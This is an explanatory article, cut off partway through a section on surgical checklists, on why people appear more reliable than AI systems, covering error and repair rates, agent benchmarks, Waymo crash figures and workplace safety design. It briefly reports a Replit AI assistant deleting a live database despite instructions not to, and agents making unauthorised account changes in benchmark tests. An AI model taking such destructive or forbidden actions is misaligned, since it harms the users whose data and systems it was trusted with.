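# Why people are more reliable than AI systems: job design, error correction and learning from few examples

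## What does it mean for a person or an AI system to be reliable?

Reliability is how consistently a person or system does a task correctly and without serious harm, across repeated attempts and varied conditions. Engineers have long measured it in aircraft, reactors and cars. The comparison between people and artificial intelligence is newer. It began because AI systems pass harder tests every year but still fail, in ways that are hard to predict, at work that most people manage without much trouble.

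Most of the AI systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by editing files or changing records in an airline's booking system. An agent's mistake can take effect before anyone has looked at it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

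*Humans are very reliable agents* (alyssavance, 2022), a post on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, tried to explain why self-driving cars were still rare when programs for images and text had improved so fast. It argued that researchers judge models by average-case performance, the share of ordinary test items a model gets right, while a car has to match people's worst-case performance, the rate of the gravest failures, such as fatal crashes. The post roughly estimated that rate at one in ten billion decisions for American drivers. By comparison, the best models for reading handwritten digits, an easy task, got about 99.9% right, or one error in a thousand.

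One reader, gwern, objected that such counts depend on what they include. Guns look very safe in the post's figures because they count accidental deaths but not suicides or murders. alyssavance replied that intentional killing is more like misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goal, than like error. The distinction matters because an agent can pursue a harmful aim very dependably, and greater reliability would then make the harm worse.

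A later exchange of comments, on the page where Cleo Nardo posts short notes to the same forum, turned to causes. One participant called unreliability the main obstacle that making models larger had failed to remove. Another asked where human reliability comes from, and got three answers:

- Jobs have a structure that makes human mistakes less fatal.
- People make plenty of mistakes, but they are probably better at detecting and correcting them.
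- People learn more from fewer examples, though the participant who offered this answer thought it the most debatable.

The explanation based on jobs combines two ideas. The first is a selection effect. If only the tasks that people do well became jobs, a comparison across jobs makes people look more reliable than they are. The second is adaptation of work, in which people changed tools, rules and procedures over many decades until ordinary mistakes did little damage.

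### Four meanings of the word

Testing any of these answers requires some agreement on what to measure, and "reliable" can refer to at least four properties. The most familiar is a low average error rate, which is normally measured with a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Suppose two agents each succeed on 50% of a benchmark. Agent A solves the same half of the tasks every time, while Agent B solves any given task about half the time. An employer could give Agent A the tasks it can do and leave the rest to people, but couldn't divide the work this way with Agent B.

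Agent B lacks Agent A's consistency, which means getting the same result on every attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used measure of consistency. In its simulated customer service tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer, consults a policy document and changes a database. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in the one correct state and gives the customer the necessary information. The researchers repeat each task and compute pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. (Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the good attempt.) GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding on all eight of eight attempts was about 25%.

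If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving every task and its attempts were independent, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on only 2% of tasks. If it had always solved certain tasks and never the others, it would have done so on 61%. The actual result lies between the two, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally.

Consistency does not imply correctness. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task five times, taking the share *p* of successes, and averaging (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. An agent that always fails therefore scores 1, the same as an agent that always succeeds. Current systems do sometimes fail consistently. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, 11 of 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts at a task labelled "divert", and the best agent did so on 11% of those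 tasks. The failures recurred from attempt to attempt. By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved each task labelled "stop" either on all three attempts or on none.

Doing similar tasks in varied conditions is a harder test than repeating an identical task, and it is closer to what a job demands. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests agents on 33 types of office task, each in ten versions with different records and field values, and measures whether an agent can handle all the versions it gets. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee (2026) examined roughly 9,000 attempts by six agents at software tasks and found that some agents behaved much the same way each time they repeated a task but had no stable strategy across different tasks. Agents with similar success rates could differ sharply in this respect. Rabanser and colleagues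 found that most agents coped well when tools failed or data formats changed, but many still had trouble when the instructions were paraphrased.

A third property is knowing when one is likely to be wrong, which has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated confidence matches results, so an agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. Discrimination means that confidence is higher on the tasks the agent gets right than on those it gets wrong. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its user cannot tell which 20% of its work is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had improved on customer service tasks but not on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended research and file-handling tasks.

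Recognising when not to answer can substitute for accuracy if someone else is available to take the difficult cases. Ivan Vendrov, commenting on alyssavance's post, guessed that existing networks could misread fewer than one digit in a million if they were allowed to answer "I don't know" for the most confusing 0.2%. Another commenter doubted that networks could yet recognise those cases dependably, especially in harder tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and either abstains or passes the case to a person.

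Finally, "reliable" can mean that a person or a system rarely causes disaster. In this sense, the severity of a failure matters as well as its frequency. Aviation regulators in the United States aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they allow minor failures, such as a burnt-out reading lamp, far more often. Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's risk as the probability that it breaks a rule, such as the rule against unauthorised changes to an account, multiplied by the average severity of its violations. They leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the catastrophic damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

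These properties have not improved together. Across 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the same researchers found large gains in accuracy but only small ones in their overall score. Rule violations fell markedly, while consistency barely improved. The study covers two benchmarks, one with only 26 usable tasks, and an AI judge scored the violations, so the size of each trend is uncertain. Still, the results make it hard to assume that the other properties improve whenever test scores rise.

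### Nines, and the trouble with measuring them

Engineers often count reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. This makes it easier to see improvements that look small as percentages. A clerk who processes 1,000 forms a day would spoil ten at 99% reliability and one at 99.9%. In alyssavance's experience of commercial AI work, each additional nine typically takes about as much engineering effort as the one before.

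High reliability also takes many trials to prove. After *N* independent attempts without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Establishing six nines (99.9999% reliability) would therefore take three million attempts without a failure. The standard test for handwritten digits has 10,000 images, so even a flawless score would establish only a failure rate below roughly one in 3,300. A handful of those digits are ambiguous or mislabeled, which further limits what the test can establish.

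Records of human accidents avoid the problem because they cover so much activity, such as all the miles people in a country drive in a year. But a benchmark normally counts all wrong answers, while an accident record counts only the wrong decisions that nobody corrected in time and that happened to do serious harm. ArthurB, another commenter under the post, pointed out that drivers can easily correct most of their decisions with another decision. Comparing 99.9% accuracy on digits with ten nines of reliability in driving therefore compares how often mistakes happen with how often they lead to serious accidents.

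### A simple model of mistakes, repairs and harm

A small model keeps the two apart. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Suppose that a task has *n* steps, and let

- *e* be the raw error rate, the chance of a mistake at one step before anyone has had the chance to repair it;
- *r* be the repair share, the share of mistakes that someone notices and puts right before they spoil the result;
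- *h* be the harm share, the share of unrepaired mistakes that lead to a serious loss.

An unrepaired mistake then occurs at any step with probability *e*(1 − *r*). If the steps are independent and a single unrepaired mistake spoils the task,

chance of success = (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^*n*

expected serious losses per task = *n* × *e* × (1 − *r*) × *h*

If a worker has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step task and repairs none, the chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%. If the worker repairs nine in ten mistakes, the chance of an unrepaired mistake at each step falls to 0.1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or 90%. The table also includes the harm share.

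| Raw error rate (*e*) | Repair share (*r*) | Harm share (*h*) | Success on 100 steps | Expected serious losses per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 90% | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.1% | 37% | 1 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 0.1 |

Each explanation of human reliability affects a different variable. Better learning lowers *e*. For example, a driver who has learned the right lesson from a few icy mornings makes fewer mistakes on the next one. Error correction raises *r*. Adapting work to people lowers *h*, as a crash barrier does, and can also raise *r* by giving them a warning light, a second signature or an undo button.

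The table also shows why accident statistics alone cannot settle the dispute. A tenfold reduction in the error rate, the share of mistakes left unrepaired or the harm share (*h*) cuts serious losses by the same amount. Lowering *h* does not raise the success rate, so a workforce could fail at most of its tasks and still have few disasters. Success rates can therefore distinguish a lower *h* from the other two improvements, but they cannot distinguish those two from each other. For example, a worker who errs at 1% of steps and repairs nine mistakes in ten gets the same results as one who errs at 0.1% and repairs nothing. Telling them apart requires watching them work and counting the mistakes they catch.

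Because the three factors multiply, the nines that each contributes add up. Suppose people suffer 1,000 times fewer serious losses per step than an AI system doing the same work, which is a gap of three nines. Each factor might contribute one nine, or a single factor might account for nearly the whole gap.

Selection changes which tasks are compared, but leaves *e*, *r* and *h* unchanged. Suppose people fail at 0.1% of attempts on five tasks and 10% on another five, while a machine fails at 10% on the first five and 0.1% on the others. Over all ten tasks, people and the machine are equally reliable. But if only the five tasks that people do better became jobs, the machine would fail a hundred times as often as people in a survey of jobs.

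The model leaves out a good deal, including dependence between steps. Mistakes tend to cluster. If half of all tasks carry no risk of error and the other half carry a 2% risk at each step, the average error rate is still 1%, but without repair 57% of the tasks succeed, compared with 37% if every step carries a 1% risk. An early misunderstanding can also spoil everything that follows. Only measurement can establish how the risk of failure changes during a long task. Dependence also makes checking less effective. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent checks is a mistake.

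Repairs can also make things worse. Suppose that the worker with the 1% error rate, who repairs nine mistakes in ten, also mistakenly changes 1% of the correct steps and makes them wrong. Success on 100 steps then falls to about 33%, lower than with no checking. Correct steps outnumber mistakes by 99 to 1, so even a small rate of false alarms, if the worker acts on them, can cancel the benefit of repairing most mistakes.

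The three quantities are not independent, because people adjust their behaviour to the reliability they expect. *The valley of medium reliability* (2018), a blog post, illustrates this with flood insurance. People on a flood plain have it and people on a mountain do not need it, so those most at risk live in between, where a flood is possible but has not happened yet. A moderately reliable machine can likewise leave its supervisors unprepared for its mistakes. If its error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but its supervisors relax and catch only half of its mistakes instead of nine in ten, the rate of unrepaired mistakes rises from 0.1% to 0.25%.

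## How large is the gap between human and AI reliability?

The estimate that American drivers make one fatal error in ten billion decisions suggests that the gap is enormous. To reach it, alyssavance took a rate of about one death per 100 million miles driven and assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. Multiplying the two gives ten billion decisions per death. As a percentage, that is 99.99999999% reliability, or ten nines. (The post prints an eleventh nine by mistake, and its percentage for flying also has one nine too many.)

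The estimates for flying and surgery work the same way. Before the pandemic, there were about 40 million commercial flights a year and a handful of fatal crashes. If each flight gives the pilot 100 chances to crash the plane, that is roughly one fatal error per billion chances, or nine nines. Cosmetic surgery kills about one in 300,000 healthy patients. If each operation gives the surgeon 200 chances to kill the patient, that is one fatal error per 60 million chances, or nearly eight nines.

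By 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had reached about 99.997% reliability with its text generation models, so by this measure they failed about 300,000 times as often as a driver. A digit classifier with 99.9% accuracy failed ten million times as often as a driver. alyssavance acknowledged that the numbers were rough, but was confident that any method of calculation would show people to be many orders of magnitude more reliable.

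### Redoing the sum

The result depends heavily on what counts as a decision. The figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess, equal to almost one a second at 30 miles an hour. If a decision means a deliberate choice, such as when to pull out, a driver might make one a mile, and reliability falls to eight nines. If it means any small adjustment of the wheel or pedals, a driver might make ten a second, or 1,200 a mile, and reliability rises to eleven nines, even though the driving is the same. The estimates alyssavance gives for other activities use different units, such as rounds fired for gun accidents and customers served for racist outbursts by McDonald's staff, so it makes little sense to rank them.

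Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, reports 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, which implies about 3.3 trillion miles of driving. The National Safety Council (NSC), a non-profit organisation, lists how many drivers were in each kind of crash that year and adds its own estimate of crashes not reported to the police. The table below divides the miles by the number of drivers in each kind of crash, again assuming 100 decisions per mile. The number of nines is the base-10 logarithm of the number of decisions per failure.

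| What counts as a failure | Drivers involved, 2024 | Miles per driver involved | Decisions per failure | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal crash | 55,620 | 59 million | 5.9 billion | 9.8 |
| Crash with an injury or death | 3.1 million | 1.05 million | 105 million | 8.0 |
| Any police-reported crash | 10.9 million | 301,000 | 30 million | 7.5 |
| Any crash, reported or not | 23.3 million | 142,000 | 14 million | 7.2 |

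Counting every crash instead of only the fatal ones lowers drivers' measured reliability by 2.6 nines. Many of the drivers in these crashes were hit by another vehicle and did nothing wrong, so the table somewhat overstates how often drivers fail. The choice of year hardly matters, since NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the death rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles.

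Even the last row counts only crashes, so it is still far from the raw error rate. One commenter under alyssavance's post suspected that people given under a second to look classify images less accurately than neural networks. The commenter thought drivers avoid disaster by acting conservatively, for example by slowing down when they see something ahead that they don't understand. The standard digit test gives a classifier no chance to slow down and look again. It would be fairer to compare the classifier's error rate with how often people make mistakes.

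### How often people make mistakes

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, cite estimates that people cause 50% to 90% of accidents in dangerous industries, depending on the sector, and an NHTSA figure of 94% for road crashes. They warn that the label "human error" tends to hide problems in the wider system. These shares do not measure how often people make mistakes, because even very careful workers will cause most of the accidents if equipment hardly ever fails.

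Human reliability analysis, a branch of safety engineering, tries to estimate how often people make errors. Engineers break a job into steps, give each step a nominal error probability, and adjust it for conditions such as stress. The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear industry. They put the chance of missing an item at about 0.1% for workers who tick off each item on a short written checklist, about 1% for those who use a long list without ticking items off, and about 5% for those who have a written procedure but don't use it. Many of the handbook's values rest on expert judgement, so they could be several times too high or too low.

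Error rates in office work can be at least as high. Raymond Panko, who has studied spreadsheets for decades, found that people typically make mistakes in a few per cent of the cells that contain formulas. At a rate of 2%, a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake.

At a single step, people seem to have between one and three nines, while the digit classifier had three. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap of seven nines does not appear at this level. As an illustration, if drivers also got 0.1% of their decisions wrong, then at 100 decisions a mile they would make one wrong decision every ten miles, or ten million for every death. The low error rate would account for only three of the ten nines. The other seven would come from people correcting their mistakes and from mistakes that do no serious harm.

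Flying may be similar. Another commenter recalled reading that pilots make about one error every six minutes but have time to detect and correct it. The commenter gave no source, but if the figure is right, pilots make 20 errors on a two-hour flight. In a year with 40 million such flights and four fatal crashes, they would make 200 million errors per fatal crash.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

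Comparing people and machines over the same distance avoids having to count decisions. In 2022, alyssavance pointed out that Google's self-driving project had not reached large scale after thirteen years. That project became the taxi company Waymo. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo uses police crash records and mileage data from the areas where it operates to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the distance its cars have driven. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police, it raises the human rate for crashes with any injury. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, both for human drivers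 and for its own cars. Waymo's researchers published the method and an earlier set of results, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
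| Injury, single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

On these figures, the machine is more reliable than human drivers by about 1.3 nines for serious injuries and three-quarters of a nine for injuries of any kind. It had three serious crashes in 271 million miles, or one per 90 million miles. By alyssavance's arithmetic, that is one in nine billion decisions. Alyssavance had estimated about the same reliability for human drivers, but counted only deaths, which are much rarer than serious injuries.

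Waymo produced the comparison itself, so it matters how much the result depends on its choices. Without a correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Chance may have kept the number of serious crashes as low as three, but even if the underlying rate implied nine, human drivers would be expected to have about six times that number.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cites another analysis, by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the cars had 88% fewer property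 damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the latest cars, which have modern driver assistance, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

Some of the difference in injuries also arises because driverless taxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to get hurt. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When the driverless car had a passenger on board, the driverless figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. This weakens the figures for injuries in general, but not those for pedestrians, because an empty car endangers them as much as an occupied one.

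The human benchmark includes people who were drunk, tired or texting. One commenter under alyssavance's post thought that a self-driving car should have to match a rested and attentive driver, while another replied that the average driver is the right standard because those are the drivers the cars would replace. Waymo has compared its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The data also come from only one company, in cities with little snow. Few other operators publish the mileage needed to compare crash rates.

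Deaths, the measure in the 2022 post, are still too rare for a firm comparison. If a fleet had driven 271 million miles without a death, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its death rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, the national average for human drivers in 2025.

### Different mistakes

Driverless cars also tend to have different kinds of crashes from human drivers. Jang compared the types of crashes in federal reports from all operators with those in a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human share, depending on which crashes Jang counted. A language model classified the crashes from the operators' descriptions, and it was right in 74%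 of the cases Jang could check. Correcting its known errors made the single-vehicle difference larger, but Jang could not check the turning crashes as directly.

In rear-end collisions, human-driven vehicles hit another vehicle about as often as they are hit. Driverless cars hit another vehicle only about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit. This ratio would make them look safer than they are if they braked so abruptly that others ran into them more often, but Jang found no sign of that in the data. The result fits Waymo's figures, where rear-end crashes show the smallest reduction, because a car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

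A person and a machine with the same overall error rate can therefore fail in different situations. Several commenters under alyssavance's post made this point, and one added that people notice the machine mistakes no human would make but give machines no credit for avoiding common human ones. In arithmetic, the most familiar case, a spreadsheet program adds up a long column correctly every time, and the mistakes Panko counted were in the formulas and numbers people had typed into it.

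### AI agents doing office work

Waymo had many years to engineer a system for one task, driving, whereas language model agents have to handle whatever task a user gives them. The broadest attempt to measure how reliably they do this is a Princeton study that Rabanser and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They had 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic attempt the customer service tasks of τ-bench and the open-ended tasks of GAIA five times each.

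The researchers then changed the conditions. They reworded each instruction in five ways without altering its meaning, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was of having succeeded. From all this they computed twelve scores between 0 and 1:

- Four measure consistency, in results, in the kinds of action taken, in the order of those actions, and in the time and money spent.
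- Three measure robustness, to failing tools, to changed data formats and to reworded instructions.
- Three measure how well the agent's confidence predicts its success.
- Two measure safety, as the frequency and the severity of broken rules.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and prediction. Its small rise over 24 months of releases came mainly from τ-bench, with almost no improvement on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench may make steady behaviour easier because it gives the agent a small set of tools and a predictable database, while GAIA requires it to use the open web.

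Consistency of results stayed low for all the models. Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent for a refund, and in five identical attempts the agent approves it three times and refuses it twice. If approval is correct, the agent succeeded 60% of the time, and its consistency score for this task is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. Four approvals would give a score of 0.36, and five would give 1. A 60% success rate scores so low because it is close to a coin toss, and two customers with the same claim could easily get different answers.

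This happened even though the researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Small differences in how servers carry out the calculations can still lead an agent to act differently. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can find more ways to do a task.

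Calibration improved most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, but discrimination remained weak. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at identifying successful attempts, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

### Would more capable models be reliable anyway?

Measuring reliability separately from accuracy is useful while models still make mistakes, because equally accurate models can differ in consistency and in how well they cope with reworded requests. Rabanser and colleagues accept that separate measures would be unnecessary for an agent that never fails, since it would be consistent by definition and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. But they argue that current models are far from that point on realistic tasks, and they expect this to continue because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

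By their formula, the objection holds for consistency only when accuracy on the work in question is very high. For a given average accuracy *a*, the consistency score is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, and it then equals (2*a* − 1)². At 60% accuracy, consistency can lie anywhere between 0.04 and 1, so accuracy barely constrains it. At 90% it must be at least 0.64, and at 99% at least 0.96. Greater capability would therefore force consistency up at high accuracy, but it would not determine whether the agent misnames a folder or deletes a database in the remaining 1% of cases.

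The study also has no human baseline, so it shows that agents are inconsistent but not whether they are less consistent than the people who do such work. Two clerks may well decide the same refund claim differently, and one clerk may decide it differently on another day. Testing people the same way would be awkward, because someone who sees an identical request five times will remember their earlier answers. Researchers would have to disguise the repeats or give the same request to many clerks. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has timed skilled people on the tasks it gives agents, but those are mostly software tasks. The size of the gap in customer service and general office work remains unknown.

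## Do people look reliable because jobs were built around their mistakes?

Comparisons of people and machines at work mostly use jobs that people already hold. A commenter under alyssavance's post thought this made the finding that people are reliable almost circular, because tasks people were bad at would not exist or would have lower standards. Another commenter thought everyday jobs had evolved around the kinds of mistakes people make, so that these mistakes seldom lead to catastrophe.

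These are the selection and adaptation claims. If selection explains the reliability gap between people and AI systems, the gap should disappear in a fair sample of tasks. If adaptation explains it, the gap is real but partly due to the workplace.

### How selection alone can produce a gap

Suppose that people's error rate on any task is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Suppose the same is true of an AI system, and that the two rates are independent. All possible tasks then fall into four equal groups.

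| Human error rate | AI error rate | Share of all tasks | Becomes a job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 25% | Yes |
| 1% | 20% | 25% | Yes |
| 20% | 1% | 25% | No |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | No |

Across all the tasks, people and the AI system both have an average error rate of 10.5%. Among the jobs, people average 1% and the AI system still averages 10.5%, so it appears to make ten times as many mistakes. If the lower error rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, the same selection would produce a thousandfold gap. So selection could in principle explain a very large difference.

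The result depends on how strict the filter is. If one job in five were a task at which people err 20% of the time, their average error rate across jobs would rise to 4.8%, and the gap would shrink from tenfold to about twofold. Real labour markets do seem to include such tasks, since demand can evidently keep a job going even when people do it badly. Investors pay fund managers to pick stocks and record companies pay people to spot hits, though neither group does so reliably. People also worked as surgeons long before surgery was safe.

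The commenter's weaker claim, that some jobs have lower standards, is easier to defend. Nobody expects a fund manager to be right 99.9% of the time, so a bad year doesn't count as a failure the way a plane crash does.

The size of the gap also depends on whether people and machines find the same tasks difficult. If the AI system had an error rate of only 1% on 90% of the tasks people do well, its average error rate across jobs would be 2.9%, and the gap would be about threefold.

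Moravec's paradox, a popular idea in AI, is the stronger claim that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and the reverse. It is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that it was easier to get computers to play checkers than to match a one-year-old's perception and movement. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that nobody has tested this claim on a sample of tasks (*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, AI as Normal Technology newsletter, 2026). He thinks the apparent pattern is itself a selection effect, because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or to tasks on which neither makes progress, such as predicting stock prices. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ. If the first and last rows of the table above were dropped, the two error rates would look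 like perfect opposites, although the table was constructed so that they are unrelated.

*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a short forum post, makes a similar argument and concludes that we can infer little about how hard a task is for machines from how easy or hard people find it. One reply questioned whether a single scale of difficulty makes sense. Within one type of problem, such as recognising objects, the harder items may be harder for both people and computers. Between types, their abilities may differ so much that a task that is trivial for one is impossible for the other.

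Research on language models gives some support to the idea that what people find hard is only weakly related to what models find hard. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which models marked short answers, found that models did not necessarily struggle with questions on which human markers disagreed, and could struggle with questions that people marked consistently. Human disagreement tended to reflect ambiguous answers or vague marking rules, while models often had trouble with children's spelling. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people correctly answered with "lantern", while GPT-4o often answered "torch".

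Models also do not seem to detect the mismatch. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models agreed more with each other about which exam questions students would find hard, but no more closely with the students' actual results. These studies cover marking, quizzes and exams, so they do not show how closely what is hard for people matches what is hard for models across jobs. If the two partly match, selection still widens the gap, but by less than in the example.

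### Selection from the machine's side

Automation also changes which tasks are compared. Once a machine does a task well enough, employers stop paying people to do it, and it disappears from the list of human jobs. Bookkeepers, for example, once spent much of their day adding up columns of figures, which spreadsheets now do. In the example, if employers automated every job that the AI system does with 1% errors, only the second row would remain. People would then appear twenty times as reliable as the AI system, though they and the AI system are equally reliable across all tasks.

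The choice of tests can have the same effect. As Narayanan explains, researchers are drawn to tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems, because these tasks are known to be possible. They are good tests of progress, but an average over them is a poor estimate of how an AI system compares with people in general. Some benchmarks are biased the other way. Their designers like tasks that a program can mark, and these tend to have clear instructions and a single correct result, which much office work lacks.

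### How people adapt work to their mistakes

An existing job can be redesigned around workers' mistakes. Jason Crawford's *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a history of factory safety for The Roots of Progress, describes how early twentieth-century engineers did this. They enclosed blades and gears, so that a hand that slipped hit a cover. They added interlocks, which stop a machine from starting unless its guard is in place. They also added a reverse gear, so that workers could clear jams without reaching inside. Guards lower the harm share, because the worker still slips but does not lose a finger, while the reverse gear removes a dangerous step.

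Other changes make accidental inputs less harmful. The engineers designed power levers that had to be pulled outwards to start a machine, so that bumping into one turned the machine off. A commenter under alyssavance's post gave steering wheels as another example, saying that drivers who tested joysticks steered more precisely but crashed more because they could easily give an extreme input by accident. The commenter cited no study for this. Controls can also make mistakes worse. Xiao and colleagues attribute the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 to operator error combined with unclear signals on the control panel.

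Checks work by raising the share of mistakes that get repaired. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders list several in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). Copy editors read a text before it goes to print, and nurses count surgical instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in two places, so a slip in one makes the totals disagree. A checklist can remind a worker of a step or reveal that someone has missed it.

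A check is useful only while there is still time to act on it, so it helps if steps can be reversed. An appeal court can overturn a verdict, and an editor can restore a deleted paragraph. A surgeon cannot undo an incision, so hospitals mark the correct limb before the operation.

Safety engineers often picture these defences as slices of Swiss cheese, an image that Xiao and colleagues also use. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens when a mistake passes through a hole in every slice. Three independent checks that each stop 90% of mistakes would together let through one in a thousand. That adds three nines of reliability without making any worker more careful. Real checks add less if they tend to miss the same mistakes.

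### What happened in factories

Injury rates in American industry fell steeply once employers began to take safety seriously. Crawford takes the following figures from the historian Mark Aldrich. The last column converts each decline into nines.

| Industry or company | Period | Injuries per million hours, start | Injuries per million hours, end | Nines gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1907–1939 | 80.8 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
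| Portland cement | 1909–1939 | 97.0 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Paper and pulp | 1920–1939 | 46.3 | 15.2 | 0.5 |
| DuPont | 1912–1937 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Some of this came from shorter working weeks and lower turnover, which meant fewer workers were new to their jobs. After allowing for both, Aldrich estimated that safety technology and practices reduced injuries by 3.7% a year between 1926 and 1945, or by about half overall. That is 0.3 of a nine, and the estimate does not cover the earlier years.

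The factories themselves were also partly responsible for the high early injury rate. Records from before 1900 are thin, but officials at the time believed that workshops with hand tools had been safer. Aldrich found that each additional horsepower per worker went with a rise of up to 3% in the injury rate. Some of the later improvement therefore came from removing a danger that badly designed machines had created, and the early rate overstates how unreliable people were before the machines came.

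The change began with new state laws rather than with greater care by workers. The laws made employers pay for injuries at work regardless of who was at fault, which raised the cost of a fatal accident from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. Large companies responded by setting up safety departments. Workers often resisted the new rules, and management had to train and coax them into using the guards.

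These figures measure harm to workers, so they are weak evidence of how well the workers did their jobs. Injuries at a steel mill could fall while the mill produced as many faulty pipes as before.

### Surgery and the disputed checklist

Surgery offers a more direct test, because researchers can compare patients' outcomes before and after a single change. In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world, then introduced a 19-item checklist and followed another 3,955. The surgical team paused to go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. For instance, they confirmed the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counted needles and sponges at the end.

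The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, an improvement of about a quarter of a nine, and the rate of serious complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34% to 57%.

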